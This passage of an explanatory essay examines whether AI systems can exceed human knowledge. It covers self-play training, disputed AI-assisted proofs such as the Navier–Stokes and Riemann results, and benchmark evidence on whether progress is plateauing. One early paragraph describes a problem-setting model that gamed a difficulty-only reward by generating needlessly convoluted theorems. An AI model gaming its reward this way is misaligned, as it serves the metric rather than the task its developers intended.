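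Some methods called self-play also train a model to match human data. In SPIN, a model learns by comparing human-written answers with those of its own previous version. The survey cites a proof that the model's output converges on the distribution of the human data. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) tested a related method for six rounds and found that performance levelled off after the third. The level argument fits these methods well because their goal is still imitation.

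A perfect verifier does not guarantee that a system will set itself useful problems. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to prove theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every proof. One copy of the model set problems and another solved them. When the setter's reward depended only on difficulty, it began to produce needlessly complicated theorems. More than 80% of them ended in a list of alternatives joined by "or".

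The researchers added a third copy of the model as a guide, which scored each new problem on its clarity and its relevance to a theorem the solver had not yet proved. They multiplied this score by the reward for difficulty, so a hard problem received little reward if it was unclear or irrelevant. After 200 rounds, the small model had solved more of the 3,323 target theorems than a version with 671 billion parameters could solve with four attempts at each theorem. The comparison favours the small model, which had made about 1,600 attempts at each theorem and trained on its successes.

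Bailey and colleagues also fitted curves to estimate where progress would stop. The estimated final share of theorems solved was 7% higher with guided self-play than with reinforcement learning alone. The type of curve they used always levels off, so they assumed a limit rather than showing that one exists. People also supplied some of the guidance. The target theorems came mostly from existing school and university problems, and the researchers refined the guide's instructions after looking for flaws in the problems it approved.

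Other recent methods also return to human material to keep self-play useful. *GASP* (2026) directs it towards difficult programming problems from existing collections, and solved some that every method it was compared with had missed. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SPADE*, trained a model to write whole interactive environments, such as a word game that gives feedback after each guess, and then to solve them. The model also writes a hint for each environment, and its reward for designing the environment is

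average score with the hint − average score without it

If the model scores 0.7 with the hint and 0.2 without it, the environment earns 0.5. Environments that are impossible even with the hint, or easy without it, earn nothing because the hint doesn't change the model's score.

With a 30-billion-parameter model, this method scored 5.3 points higher on average than the best method that used a fixed set of environments. Liu and colleagues found that it was critical to show the designer documents from a large pretraining collection. They argue that without these documents, a model cannot set challenges that go beyond what it already knows, and tends to amplify its own errors. Self-play has therefore reduced the need for human answers more than the need for human text.

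### What human knowledge still provides

Defenders of language models reply that human text makes learning from experience practical, because a model that began by producing random text would almost never earn a reward. In Go, a network trained on human games also started out stronger, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it within a day because it could start learning from random play.

A human starting point could still become a disadvantage later. Silver and Sutton think human language is highly unlikely to be the best medium for reasoning, and they expect systems to discover more efficient ones through experience. AlphaGo Master's defeat fits that view but is weak support for it, because it was a single match between programs that also differed in other ways. The language-model experiments cannot settle the question, because all of these models began with pretraining.

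Rogers makes a different objection, that human knowledge is a large part of what a language model has to learn. She argues that the comparison with games fails because a program can play another million games of Go whenever it needs more data, but it cannot generate new facts about how people use a word. However long it practised alone, a system could not discover what "breakfast" means or how people in Japan greet one another.

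Silver and Sutton partly anticipate this point. They write that experience and human data are not exact opposites, since a dog learns entirely from experience, and people are part of that experience. A system could learn a language by talking to people instead of reading their books, but it would still depend on them, because a word's meaning comes entirely from how people use it. That dependence need not limit what the system learns about physics, where the result of an experiment does not depend on what people believe.

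## Have language models found things no human knew?

In its strictest form, the human ceiling means that a model cannot find anything beyond what people collectively know. Only a result that is new to everyone would refute this. Most experiments on reinforcement learning and self-play cannot produce such a result, because they used problems with known answers. By December 2026, however, AI companies had claimed hundreds of new results in mathematics, including solutions to some of its most famous open problems.

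### What counts as a discovery

The result has to be new, which can be hard to establish. In October 2025, OpenAI manager Kevin Weil wrote that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website listing Erdős's problems, replied that "open" on his site only means that he doesn't know of a solution. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, GPT-5 had only found published work that Bloom had missed.

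The result also has to be correct, and someone other than the developer should be able to confirm that it is. Finally, outsiders need to know what people contributed. If a mathematician supplies the decisive idea and a model fills in the details, the result is weak evidence that models can make discoveries.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, meets all three conditions for a narrow class of problems. A language model proposes changes to a computer program, and an automatic scorer runs and scores each new version. The system keeps the best versions and gives them to the model to change further. After many rounds, the program may be better than any that people have written.

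AlphaEvolve found a new way to multiply some matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. The ordinary method for two 2×2 matrices takes eight multiplications. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a method that takes seven, and applying it twice multiplies 4×4 matrices with 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of 64. AlphaEvolve's method needs only 48 when the entries are complex numbers, which anyone can confirm by multiplying out the formulas. People chose the problem and wrote the program that scored candidate methods, but the new method came from the system's search.

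AlphaEvolve depends on a scorer that can rank imperfect attempts. Many open problems have no such scorer, since an incomplete proof has no obvious score. Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős set, from September 2026, contains 68 open problems. Within a fixed budget, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other models Epoch AI ran solved none. A 3% success rate is low, but because the list of problems is fixed, nobody can report only the successes.

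### The Navier–Stokes problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how liquids and gases flow. For a fluid that keeps a constant density of 1, they are

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = −∇p + ν∇²u + f

∇ · u = 0

Here u is the fluid's velocity at each point, p is its pressure, ν is its viscosity (how strongly it resists flowing) and f is any outside force, such as stirring. The term (u · ∇)u describes how the flow carries its own motion along, which can make small swirls stronger. The term ν∇²u smooths the flow out. For about 90 years, mathematicians did not know whether this smoothing always prevents a blowup in three dimensions, where the speed becomes infinite in a finite time. The question is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each.

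On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* announced that an internal system had proved that a blowup can happen. Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?* describes the solution as a vortex that spirals towards a point and stretches along its axis, speeding up as it shrinks while its total energy stays finite. The fluid starts at rest, and a smooth outside force sets it moving. Clay's official statement of the problem allows such a force, but the proof does not settle whether a blowup can happen without one.

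About 10,000 AI agents worked on the Navier-Stokes problem for 88 hours. They exchanged 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean so that a computer could check it. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) said that, if the result held up, it would be by a significant margin the most important proof yet found by an AI model.

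It has mostly held up. On 11 September the Clay institute said the problem had "apparently been settled". In October a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean code does not match the argument in OpenAI's paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen still thinks the code contains a real solution, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The mismatch therefore casts more doubt on the paper than on the theorem.

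The human contribution is much harder to settle. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had spent almost a year working on related equations with help from AI models. They made a breakthrough on 15 August. OpenAI began its effort on 1 September, after hearing rumours that someone had solved two Millennium problems. In Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), Buckmaster says that he and Alpöge had been putting their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and that he got no answer when he asked again whether OpenAI had trained its model on them.

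OpenAI denies using the drafts. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* quotes it as saying that its researchers and agents "did not see any of their work" before its release, and that an internal investigation ruled out any influence through training. No outsider can verify this without access to OpenAI's records. Even if the denial is true, the rumours still helped OpenAI by showing that the time was right to attack these problems. However, Buckmaster and Alpöge's result concerned the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, so the step to Navier–Stokes would still be new.

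On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge published a 79-page paper that claims a blowup with no outside force, which would be a stronger result. They had not yet released numerical data that others need to check a key step, so the result does not yet count as a confirmed discovery.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of results. An unreleased model produced them in an internal evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. If each family answers one problem, OpenAI published results on about 9% of the problems it tried. The true success rate could be higher, because OpenAI left out results it considered insignificant, or lower, because some of the published proofs may be wrong.

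Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results come with a Lean proof. Mathematicians have to read the papers to confirm the rest. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October because a sign error invalidated an argument in one of them and the other two depended on it. It also revised 14 others to fix problems with proofs, hypotheses and citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*.

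Seventeen faulty manuscripts out of 722 is a small share, but few people had read the papers by then, so the final error rate is hard to estimate. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but he also expects some of the proofs to contain errors that may be serious. He is most concerned about the results without a Lean proof. He also wants OpenAI to release the problems its model failed on, which would give a better idea of what the model can do.

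Mathematicians disagree about how useful the papers are. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop, while Michael Douglas of Harvard said their release began a new era. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician says a colleague found the solution to one of his favourite problems unintelligible. As a quick check, she asked ChatGPT about one of the best-known results. It called the proof "a serious hallucination", but this didn't settle whether the proof was correct, because a language model's opinion is not an independent check.

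Some of the results bear on the argument that models inherit people's errors. Several mathematicians told Scientific American that nobody at OpenAI was likely to have thought of the questions the manuscripts answer, because the questions were very specialised or the answers went against what experts believed. They suspect that the model chose some of the problems itself, and OpenAI did not respond when the magazine asked. If the mathematicians are right, the model did more than answer questions, which would weaken Farrell and colleagues' claim that large models only transmit what people have discovered.

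A later claim could be a clearer example. On 26 October OpenAI announced a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which would limit how fast any algorithm can solve a certain type of problem. Computer scientists had long assumed it was true, and the model's training text presumably mostly reflected that assumption. If the disproof is correct, a model has disproved a belief that most experts shared and no one had yet corrected. OpenAI released the model's output so that experts could begin to assess it.

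### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns the zeta function. For any number s greater than 1, its value is

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

Mathematicians extend the function to almost all complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part. The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis is that every other zero has a real part of 1/2. The positions of the zeros determine how far the number of primes below a given value can differ from the standard estimate.

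AI systems made progress on the problem in stages. Mathematicians had already proved that at least 41.6% of the zeros lie on the line where the real part is 1/2. In August 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had improved on such results. In one of its October manuscripts, OpenAI claimed that no zero has a real part above 7/8. On 20 November, Alpöge released a proof of the full hypothesis, which he had found with an internal version of Claude.

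He released it as 17 million lines of Lean code. Within a day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves the Riemann hypothesis exactly as stated in Mathlib, Lean's shared mathematics library, where experts had already checked the wording. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. Two of these checkers have themselves been formally proved unable to accept a false proof.

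These checks make an error very unlikely. A flaw would have to get past several separately written programs, and a bug in one is unlikely to appear in the others, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains. The certificate covers only the original hypothesis, although Alpöge says his method also proves a more general version. The hypothesis rules out zeros with a real part above 7/8, so the certificate also implies that the claim in OpenAI's October manuscript is true, but it doesn't show that the manuscript's argument is valid.

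No person had read the whole proof when the checkers accepted it. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, puts the written version at 60,000 pages, and Alpöge thinks most of it is unnecessary. Most mathematicians already believed the hypothesis, so for now they have learned only that they were right. They hope to learn from the proof why the hypothesis is true, and some are working on shorter versions.

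Claude found the proof with help from Alpöge, who chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Claude then "far outpaced" him, in his words, and supplied key steps. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* notes that he does not yet consider himself an expert in the parts Claude worked out. This account is plausible because it credits Claude with the parts Alpöge cannot explain, but it comes from an employee of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Nobody outside the company can tell whether Claude would have succeeded without Alpöge's choice of approach.

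It is also possible that a person already knew how to prove the hypothesis. Months before Alpöge's announcement, Alessandro Masullo had shared a draft proof of about 900 pages with other mathematicians. The Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil made it public hours after the announcement. There is no sign that Claude had access to the draft, and the proof may not be correct. According to TechRadar's *Claude may have cracked a $1 million math problem*, several people have since used AI to find possible problems in it.

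The result still surprised people who follow the field. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. Professional forecasters had given a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year.

### Are these results only recombinations?

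A sceptic could accept that the proofs are new and correct but argue that the models only combined known methods by trying a huge number of possibilities. Several of the results do build on earlier human work. A Mastodon commenter, theHigherGeometer (2026), credits the Navier–Stokes result to a research programme started by the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. OpenAI has also proved that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, has a sound mathematical basis. The proof solves half of another Millennium problem and builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s.

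The physicist Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the Yang–Mills problem, thinks Balaban's programme faced no obvious obstacles but was very complicated. In Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, he says ten people like Balaban would have finished it by the 1990s. On this view, the model did work that mathematicians had been unable or unwilling to do.

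Human mathematicians also build on known methods. Before 2026 the only solved Millennium problem was the Poincaré conjecture, and Grigori Perelman solved it by completing a programme that Richard Hamilton had begun two decades earlier. The Clay institute's rules allow it to share a prize with the author of earlier work on which a solution depends. If discoveries that build on known methods didn't count, most human discoveries wouldn't count either.

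Heavy search doesn't fully explain the results either. Suppose a proof has 30 steps, with ten plausible choices at each step, and only one sequence works. There are 10^30 sequences, but OpenAI's agents produced only about 10^11 tokens in their work on Navier–Stokes. The agents could not have succeeded without a good sense of which ideas were promising. Many of the results in the 722 manuscripts took much less searching, since the average one used about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

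It is less clear whether any of the proofs contains a fundamentally new idea. TechSpot reports that James Maynard, a mathematician at the University of Oxford, said of Claude's August result that the problem needed "a new real idea" and that the result seemed to provide one. Tao said in March that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would almost certainly require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. Claude's proof may contain one of these, but it is so long and rough that no one has been able to tell yet.

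The other half of the Yang–Mills problem, proving that the theory predicts no massless particles, would be a good test of the recombination argument. Witten guesses that a solution is "pretty far off" because there is no earlier work like Balaban's to build on. If a model solved it soon, the argument would be much weaker.

### Models trained only on old text

With current models, it is hard to rule out that an idea came from an obscure paper in their training text. As a cleaner experiment, Demis Hassabis has proposed training a model only on text written up to 1911 and seeing whether it can work out general relativity, the theory of gravity that Albert Einstein completed in 1915. Examiners could check the model's answer against the known theory, which could not have been in its training text.

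The test would need strict control over the training text. A scan of a book from 1900 may include an introduction that an editor wrote in 1960, and library records often give the wrong date. Developers would also have to avoid fine-tuning the model on answers written by people today or by a modern model. Asking the model about later events, such as the First World War, would expose some leaks. The examiners' questions could also give away the answer. For example, asking whether mass might bend space would supply much of Einstein's idea.

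Researchers have built models of this kind, though mainly to study the past. The models in one family, Ranke-4B, have 4 billion parameters and different cutoff years, the earliest being 1913. The developers trained them on about 80 billion tokens, less than 1% of what was used for Llama 3. A model trained on so little text might not understand the physics of 1911 well enough to improve on it, so a failure would be hard to interpret and a success would be far more informative.

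General relativity is a suitable choice because Einstein did not need a new experiment to find it. Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit did not quite fit Newton's theory, so the most important clue was already in print. Even a success would therefore not weaken the argument from missing experience, because someone could work out the theory from existing observations.

### Discoveries depend on a checker

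Nearly all of these successes are in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof of any length. OpenAI asked five physicists to assess its Yang–Mills proof. They confirmed that the Lean code addresses the right problem, but they do not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written version. Without the code, they would have had to follow the whole argument to accept it.

Mathematics also needs no new observations. An AI model can propose thousands of flawed arguments as long as the checker rejects them, whereas a biologist cannot run thousands of experiments to find one good idea.

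The best-known recent claim from biology is much less convincing. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had helped to discover a novel enzyme system. A research group in Copenhagen says it had already studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If so, Claude contributed much less than the announcement implied, and at least part of the discovery was not new.

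The mathematical results refute the strictest form of the human ceiling. At least one model has helped to prove a theorem that nobody is known to have proved correctly before, and OpenAI's agents appear to have proved another with little human guidance beyond the choice of problem. But besides imitating human work, these systems could search for days, run code and test their proofs in Lean. Understanding AI suggests that a model able to prove the Riemann hypothesis might still struggle outside abstract fields such as mathematics and programming, for example with planning a wedding.

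## Do measurements of AI capability show a plateau?

New results in mathematics show what AI can achieve at its best, but they are little help in judging whether models are still improving as fast as they were. For that, researchers need scores they can compare across several years of models. The main series of such scores have risen faster since 2024 than before, although many people began to report a slowdown that year.

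### The slowdown reports of 2024 and 2025

In November 2024, news organisations reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, had disappointed its developers. It improved on GPT-4, but by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Many commentators concluded that larger pretraining runs no longer produced worthwhile gains.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score, suggests another explanation. GPT-4.5 was the strongest model that didn't reason at length before answering, but it came out just after reasoning models had overtaken it. It scored 137.6, compared with 126.2 for GPT-4 two years earlier, and was about two points above the straight line Epoch AI fitted to the record scores of non-reasoning models. But OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, had already reached 142.7 in December 2024.

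GPT-5 followed in August 2025. Many users had hoped for another jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and were disappointed again. GPT-5's score of 150.0 was almost exactly on Epoch AI's trend line for reasoning models (150.1). It was 24 points above GPT-4's score, but frequent releases had split that improvement into small steps, and GPT-5 was only 2.5 points above o3-pro, which OpenAI had released two months earlier.

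The record rose to 155.1 by the end of 2025 and 161.7 by April 2026. The podcaster Rob Wiblin spent early 2026 preparing an episode on why people had become pessimistic about AI progress. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026), he says the episode may be "the worst-timed thing I've ever published".

### Why a saturated test looks like a plateau

A test score can stop rising because models have stopped improving, or because the test has run out of questions that they fail. In the second case the test is saturated. A formula that Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) uses to build an index of mathematical ability shows how this happens:

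P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

P(right) is the probability that a model answers a question correctly, θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones.

Suppose every question on a test has a = 1 and b = 0, and the best model's ability rises by one unit a year, starting from −4. The score goes from 2% to 5% in the first year, from 50% to 73% in the fifth, and from 95% to 98% in the eighth. The models improve at the same rate throughout, but a chart of the scores would show stagnation, then a surge, then a plateau.

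FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems. When Epoch AI launched it in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. Fourteen months later, in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, and Epoch AI declared the test saturated. Later models can gain at most 2.4 points on it, however much better they are.

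Faulty questions can make scores plateau below 100%. If 5% of the official answers are wrong, a perfect model will score about 95%. Stanford HAI reports that as many as 42% of the questions on GSM8K, a widely used test, are invalid. That estimate is probably too high, because the label on Stanford's chart suggests it covers only the 50 questions a statistical check found most suspicious.

Testers usually replace a saturated test with a harder one. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that the new scores are not comparable with the old ones, so there is no long-term trend to follow. Epoch AI and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, have found different ways round this problem.

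### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI estimates each model's ability and each test's difficulty from the results of models that were given several of the same tests. This lets it place GPT-4 and GPT-5 on one scale even though few tests are useful for both. The scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary, and Epoch AI fixed them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

| Release | Model | Score |
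|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 126.2 |
| February 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 126.5 |
| December 2024 | o1 | 142.7 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150.0 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 167 |

An early analysis by Epoch AI found that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. A newer analysis, with data up to September 2026, found a rise of 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. On that trend, the record would have been 165.3 when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which scored slightly higher.

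The index did level off once. GPT-4 held the record for about a year, longer than any model since, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), and the model that beat it scored only 0.3 points higher. A shorter pause began on 9 June 2026, when Claude Fable 5 set a record of 162.5. No model in Epoch AI's table beat that score in the following two months, but GPT-6 Astra then raised the record by more than four points. A few months without a new record are therefore weak evidence of a plateau.

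Individual scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI's 90% interval for GPT-5.5 Pro runs from 159.0 to 164.9, and the record normally takes five months to rise by that much. A point has no meaning outside the index, so a steady rise in points does not imply a steady rise in usefulness.

Most other measures also show that progress sped up. In April 2026 Epoch AI found strong evidence of faster progress in the index, METR's results and a set of mathematics tests. Scores on the fourth measure it checked, a test of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML, improved at a constant rate. This may be because WeirdML allows only five attempts and no outside tools, and developers have not trained models to work under those conditions. WeirdML also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a change of pace would be hard to detect.

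### METR's task horizons

METR measures how long a task a model can complete, judged by how long the same task takes a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* uses over a hundred tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR fits a curve to each model's results, which can be written as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs to complete a task, and β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The model has a 50% chance of success when t = h, so h is its 50% time horizon. The horizon measures task difficulty, and the model often finishes much faster than a person would.

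*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists time horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's 2026 figures, estimates recent growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling about every three and a half months.

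METR can no longer measure the best models well. To estimate a model's horizon, it needs tasks that the model usually fails as well as tasks that it usually completes. In January 2026, METR enlarged its collection to 228 tasks, but only 31 of them take a person eight hours or more (METR, 2026). Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, so its estimated horizon of 12 hours had an interval of 5 to 66 hours. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that all measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The series therefore cannot show whether progress slowed or sped up after the spring of 2026.

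The human times are uncertain too. METR (2026) estimates that correcting for errors in them might reduce the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, and cannot rule out 60%. At the recent rate of growth, models would make up a 60% cut in about five months. Another complaint is that METR's human testers were new to each task and took longer than someone who already knew the project would. If this inflated every human time tenfold, it would inflate every horizon tenfold too, but the doubling time would not change.

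Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that succeeding half the time is a low bar. He says that a model with a 16-hour horizon at 50% success still has plenty of room to improve at 80% or 95%, and that reliability has always been the main weakness of these systems. METR replies that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates on its tasks. It does not measure a 99% horizon, which would need many more tasks.

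### Which input drove the gains?

Overall progress can continue even if pretraining has reached a plateau, because developers have other ways to improve a model. The index seems to fit this idea, since records set by reasoning models rose by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for earlier models.

The slower series does not show a plateau in pretraining, though. It rose by only 0.3 points in the year after GPT-4, then by 11 points between February 2024 and February 2025. The reports about Orion came during its fastest year. The series ends with GPT-4.5 because Epoch AI treats every later model as a reasoning model, so it cannot show how much pretraining has contributed since then.

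Epoch AI could not separate the causes of the faster progress either, because within a few months developers used more reinforcement learning, trained models to write out their reasoning, and let them use more computing power on each answer. Marcus credits much of the recent improvement to a fourth factor, the tools around a model, such as programs that run and check its code.

The gains do not seem to come only from longer reasoning. The model itself also seems to have become much more capable, whether through pretraining or reinforcement learning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that when GPT-6 Astra had to answer without writing out any steps, its 50% horizon was probably between 15 and 40 minutes. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had predicted a horizon of about 7 minutes by 2028 and 30 minutes by the end of the decade. The estimate for Astra is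 rough because the model came close to saturating the test.

If reinforcement learning was the main cause of the faster growth, progress may slow for a different reason, which is that developers cannot keep raising the share of computing power they spend on it. A developer that spends 1% of its computing power on reinforcement learning can increase that share tenfold without buying more chips, but one that already spends half can at most double it. For this reason, *METR Time Horizons* predicts that growth will return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. The index had not slowed by September 2026, but METR's own series became unreliable just when the prediction could have been tested.

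### Figures from inside the laboratories

The best evidence of a slowdown comes from real work. OpenAI estimates how often its coding agents complete research tasks assigned by its staff, and in September 2026 the technology writer Ramez Naam read the figures for January to July as flat. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, published in November, uses newer data. It calculates that agents at OpenAI succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person about 16 minutes, while agents at Google do so on tasks that take about nine minutes. Estimates based on the Epoch index and METR's tests would put this time horizon 33 times higher at OpenAI. Naam also found that the horizon there grew far more slowly between June and October than well-known forecasts had implied.

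The same data look much less flat at other levels of reliability. The first two rows below show success rates from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) for two groups of tasks. The other two rows are rough calculations that apply METR's formula to the middle of each group (about 2.8 and 5.7 hours).

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
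| Implied 50% horizon | 50 minutes | 130 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

On this calculation, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, while the 80% horizon rose by less than a third in seven months. The agents became much better at long tasks they had usually failed, but only slightly more reliable on short ones. The 80% figures are extrapolations from longer tasks, so small errors in the success rates could change them a lot. But they are consistent with Naam's finding and suggest that Marcus is right to treat reliability separately from the length of tasks agents can sometimes complete.

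The tasks may also have changed. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the improvement may come from researchers choosing different work to delegate. This could also hide progress, because the success rate can stay flat if researchers delegate harder work as the agents improve. A fixed test avoids this problem, but its tasks are less like real work.

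iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI's own version of the Epoch index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. This is slightly faster than Epoch AI's figure of 14 points a year.

Anthropic's figures show a larger change. METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data, including results for unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and thought most of it came from researchers using AI in their work.

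The whole field has not necessarily doubled its pace, since Naam notes that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with its competitors. METR warned that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), and Anthropic removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. METR saw no sign that data, computing power or a lack of new methods would seriously hold Anthropic back over the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in that conclusion.

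### Scarce data and rising costs

In November 2026, the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a Stanford project in which a panel of experts assesses the field every five years, published its third report. Constantin (2026), in *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*, writes that the panel found that developers are running short of new, high-quality data and that computing power for the largest models costs too much. The panel expects future progress to depend more on better algorithms, smaller models and longer reasoning.

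Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher on the panel, had made a similar case in her essay *On the Slow Death of Scaling*. The essay argues that adding computing power has become a less reliable way to improve models, and that small new models often beat much larger old ones. In Epoch AI's table, for example, Gemma 3, with 27 billion parameters, scored 130.8 in March 2025, while Falcon, with 180 billion, had scored 111.7 in September 2023. This is good evidence that size is a poor guide to ability, but it is not evidence of a plateau, because the small models could only overtake the large ones if developers had found other ways to improve them.

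Rising costs are a more serious reason to expect a slowdown. If each gain needs ten times as much computing power as the last, as scaling laws imply, progress can stay steady only while spending grows exponentially. The cost of using models is rising as well. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), the median OpenAI researcher's daily use of agents, valued at list prices, rose from about $600 in mid-August 2026 to $2,400 in October. Some of that increase paid for more work rather than harder work, so it does not show that each result became more expensive.

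The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes METR's attempt to measure directly what a gain costs, with a test based on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People spend roughly $2,500 on each 1% improvement. METR let six AI models spend up to $10,000 per run on the same problem. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no improvement beyond random variation, while the newer GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made improvements of about 1% and 1.5%. Agents tend to do well with small budgets and fall behind people as budgets grow, so their returns diminish. But the difference between the older and newer models suggests that each new generation can raise the point at which that happens.

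The AI100 report seems to conflict with the *AI Index Report 2026*, which came out seven months earlier. Its headline finding is that "AI capability is not plateauing" (Stanford HAI, 2026). Its main example is SWE-bench Verified, a programming test on which performance rose from 60% to nearly 100% in a year. These figures appear to be percentages of a human baseline rather than shares of tasks solved, since the same publication gives GPT-5.1, from November 2025, a score of about 76%. The index also reports large gains on other tests. On OSWorld, a test of using a computer, agents improved from about 12% to 66%, still six points below people.

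The two reports are compatible because AI100's warning is about inputs and the AI Index's claim is about results. Scores could keep rising despite a shortage of text and affordable computing power, as long as developers find substitutes that don't run short too. AI100 describes such a shift towards reasoning. Smith (2026), in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*, also quotes AI100's finding that the pace of the past five years was "unprecedented".

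### The bias towards checkable work

Almost all of these measurements use tasks that a computer can score. Epoch AI notes that the three measures on which progress sped up are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where automatic checks also make reinforcement learning easiest. Witkin writes in *Against the METR graph* that METR's tasks rarely involve working with others, using limited resources carefully or facing consequences for mistakes.

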